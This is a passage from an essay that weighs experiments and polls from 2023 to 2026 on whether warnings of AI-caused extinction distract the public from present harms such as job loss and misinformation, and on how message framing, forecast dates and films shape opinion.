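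Only the May result of −0.42 supports the critics. People who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result, and its 95% confidence interval excludes an average fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The clear rise of 0.18 in February instead fits Häggström's suggestion that alarm about extinction might make people worry about AI in general.

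The article's title is a little stronger than these mixed results justify. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

A rating scale also makes distraction hard to detect, because a participant can give both dangers nine out of ten. But a voter choosing between two candidates has to decide which danger matters more. The first two experiments included a ranking, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. The likelihood question covered only ten years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2070 should have rated it unlikely. The low ratings for catastrophe therefore don't show that people dismiss it over a longer period.

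### Five headlines and three years of news

Participants in these experiments read five headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards. Years of coverage could affect people differently. The effect of each story might fade within days, or readers might grow tired of warnings. Coverage also influences which subjects people hear about. Someone who never reads about biased loan software is unlikely to worry about it, but the questions in the experiments reminded participants of such harms.

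The control group is also a problem. By February 2024 its members had lived through a year of prominent warnings about extinction, so the experiments compare people who had already heard a lot about catastrophe with people who had just heard slightly more. If the earlier coverage had already distracted both groups, the comparison would not show it.

Long-run comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides one useful series. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. The lack of a rise among conservatives suggests that repeated warnings don't simply raise everyone's concern. Conservatives may follow different news, or people may be taking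 their cue from politicians, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI down.

Worry about present harms is high after years of warnings about AI catastrophe. In March 2026, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Talk of extinction can therefore have reduced the share concerned about misinformation by at most 16 percentage points. It might also have made some of the 84% less worried than they would otherwise have been, but the poll can't show that.

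### What persuades people

Warnings about AI can raise people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. *Paper Summary*, a 2023 post, describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know about such risks. Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of fifty. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN interview about Stephen Hawking's warning, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

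The study had no control group, and participants who have just watched a warning can guess how the researcher hopes their answers will change. Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause extinction, and counted the warning as effective for anyone who then ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, 40% became more aware, but it leaves out anyone who moved AI down the list. If half of a group changed their answers at random, about a quarter would count as more aware even though nobody had learned anything. The rise in the average is better evidence because random changes in both directions would roughly cancel out.

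Answers to the two questions also suggest very different things about what people thought beforehand. The average estimate of 13.5% is several times the 3% median of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But according to a reply below the post, more than 90% of people didn't mention AI or robots when the group asked them to name the three most likely causes of extinction. They named climate change, asteroids or pandemics. Many people seem to have no settled view of the risk until somebody asks them for a percentage, and a few very high answers can raise an average.

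Believing in a danger is also different from acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say openly that they want to mobilise the public.

An October 2025 survey tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different messages. This method forces people to choose between messages, which the rating scales in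 Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, whose results also varied least from message to message. Existential risk did worst overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it reached fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only how messages compare with one another, so the extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject. A single message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled the mental health theme down a long way. Participants also didn't have to sign a real petition. Focus groups gave a reason to doubt the winning theme as well, since people who cared about losing their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the worry with politics.

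Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction in three ways: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't compare them.

They also had a strategic reason to welcome the result, because they take the risk of extinction seriously and hope that anger about jobs and chatbots' effects on children will create demand for rules that also reduce that risk. This reverses the distraction argument, since they plan to talk about present harms in order to prevent extinction. If the message test is right, a campaign that wants public support has little reason to make extinction its main subject.

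### Does a nearer date make people worry more?

Psychological distance is how far away something feels in time, in space or from one's own life. Construal level theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly, which could make a danger in 2060 less worrying than the same danger in 2030. If so, public concern should depend a good deal on the date given in a warning.

Few studies have tested whether the predicted date of an AI risk changes public opinion, and the best experiment concerns job loss rather than catastrophe. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer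 dates generally did not increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three forecasts did raise concern about unemployment, but not support for any policy.

Only the group that read about 2060 became significantly more worried about job loss. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang suggest that the later date may have seemed more credible. This is a reasonable guess, but a clear result in one group of about 600 people and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. In March 2024, "by 2026" was also less than three years away, while most researchers expected such machines decades later. A forecast of 2030 might be easier to believe now.

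Judging by the experiment, the public seems to pay little attention to the predicted date. An early date will therefore probably neither shock people into action, as some campaigners hope, nor cause panic, as some critics fear.

However, long-term risks can feel closer when people imagine them happening in their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that uses AI to help people write an imagined episode of this kind. In two experiments, one about science funding and the other about satellite cybersecurity, using the tool made the risks feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person to about the 65th percentile of those who read the story.

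The two experiments made the risks feel closer by nearly the same amount but changed opinions by very different amounts. Compared with the expert's story, the tool shifted policy attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and by 0.54 on satellites. Making a risk feel close therefore can't be the only thing that changes people's minds. Participants may have started with firmer views on science funding, since few people have thought about satellite security. An AI takeover is stranger than either subject and might be much harder to imagine as part of one's own life.

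### Opinion in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, polls found most Americans worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll that month in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

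Poll wording makes a large difference. Quinnipiac's 73% is 32 points higher than the 41% in YouGov's March poll, but Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially" threaten survival, while YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end the human race. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe could truthfully report concern about the first but not the second. Quinnipiac also ran its poll shortly after warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news.

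*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adates conducted from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. These answers suggest that fear of losing control of AI has not displaced concern about jobs.

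*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a report on the poll, includes an interview with a truck driver from rural Minnesota, one of the workers Ng had worried about in 2015. The driver brought up *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. This is only one driver's answer, but it fits the pattern in the experiments and the polls.

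### When people expect the danger

None of these polls asked when the danger would come. Quinnipiac's question mentions only "future AI systems", so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2100 could both say they were very concerned. We therefore can't infer from the 73% whether the public accepts the third sceptical premise, that dangerous AI is fifty to a hundred years away or more.

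Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* estimated in 2023 that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% named AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

Some members of the public made the sceptics' argument independently of Ng and Brooks. When Rethink Priorities asked people about the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, 59% agreed with it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, also by Rethink Priorities, categorised the reasons given by people who did not. A common reason was that AI was not yet a threat but might become one, and many who gave it added that other threats were more imminent.

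People's dates for powerful AI are even harder to interpret. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the American public gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2026, while experts in a separate survey gave the same chance by 2061. The public's date looks less foolish now than it must have then, but that doesn't mean people had studied the subject. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that people in Sweden who knew more about AI expected advanced capabilities later, while education and gender made no clear difference.

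Some poll answers are hard to reconcile. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025. Despite the headline, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Many respondents probably agreed with each statement without comparing it with the others, though a machine could perhaps destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, especially with human help.

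Asking the same people again may provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that includes experts and members of the public. In 2026, the panel revisited a question from its first round in 2025.

### Do evil robots mislead people?

Films gave the public its picture of dangerous AI long before the warnings of 2014. In *The Terminator*, the machines are hostile, easy to recognise and armed with guns. An indifferent machine or a person misusing a chatbot looks nothing like this.

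Experts often blame stories of distant AI catastrophe for public confusion. Interviewees in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought science fiction kept people from understanding what AI can currently do. One scholar in the arts and humanities made the same complaint about the thought experiments of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The scenarios they describe are vivid and easy to talk about, but are not necessarily the greatest risks.

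Trippenbach and colleagues think the films help people imagine losing control of AI, but also make it look like a superhero story. If they are right, their evil robots may lead people to take the danger less seriously, the opposite of what Brooks feared when he complained of fear mongering. Rethink Priorities found a little evidence for this. About 5% of the people who explained their disagreement with the extinction statement thought AI could not cause harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough. Those who cited sentience made Searle's mistake of treating consciousness as necessary for danger.

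Most people do not seem to think only of robots when they worry about AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. That order makes sense if they think misuse is the nearer danger, but it would be surprising if their ideas about AI came mainly from *The Terminator*.

A frightening film can also inform people. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced both opinion and policy. They think it had this influence because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI has no such precedent, so viewers have less to check a film against. To test whether images of killer robots mislead people, researchers could give all participants the same written warning, add a picture of a killer robot for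 half of them, and then ask what could go wrong and how soon.
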